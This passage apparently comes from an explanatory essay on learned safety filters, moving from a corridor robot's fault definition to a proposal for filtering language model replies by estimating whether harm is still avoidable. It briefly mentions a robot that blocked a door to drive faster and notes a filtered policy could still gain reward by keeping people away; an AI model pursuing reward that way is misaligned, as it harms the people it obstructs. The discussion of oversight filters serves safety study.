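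Suppose the robot in the corridor is far enough from the side door to slow down before a cart could appear 8 m ahead. Continuing at 10 m/s until it is too late to slow down is a fault. If the model contains no carts, continuing is not a fault, even if someone then pushes a cart into the robot's path.

This definition answers part of the 2018 objection, because the agent is responsible only for losses it could have prevented within the model. It is still strict, because it treats chance as an opponent. Driving on would be a fault even if a cart came through the door once in a million trips. Finding faults also requires knowing which states are safe, which the network can only estimate for a walking robot.

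A learned filter doesn't have to turn such losses into a penalty. In *FAITH*, the task policy learns only from its task reward, while the filter corrects its actions. The robot may get less reward when a person is in the way, because the filter slows it down, but it isn't penalized for being near the person. It could still get more reward by keeping people away, like the robot that blocked the door to drive faster.

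### Language models and the people who use them

The same mathematics could be used to supervise a language model. The state would be the conversation so far, the action would be the model's next words, and the failure set would contain conversations that had caused harm. V would estimate whether the model could still steer the conversation away from harm, and a filter could change a reply before harm became unavoidable.

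The hard part is deciding what to assume about the user. *Human-AI Safety* argues that the consequences of a model's outputs depend on how people respond over time, so nobody can judge them from the outputs alone. For example, a warning about which cleaning products produce a toxic gas protects most readers but could help someone who wants to make it. A filter that assumed the worst possible user would block the warning and much other useful information, just as worst-case assumptions stop a robot from moving through a crowd. If the filter instead assumed that every user was careful, it would let the warning through even after a user had announced a plan to hurt someone.

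A failure label based on the text would also leave out anything that happened after the conversation ended, so the filter could learn that a reply looked dangerous but not whether anyone acted on it.
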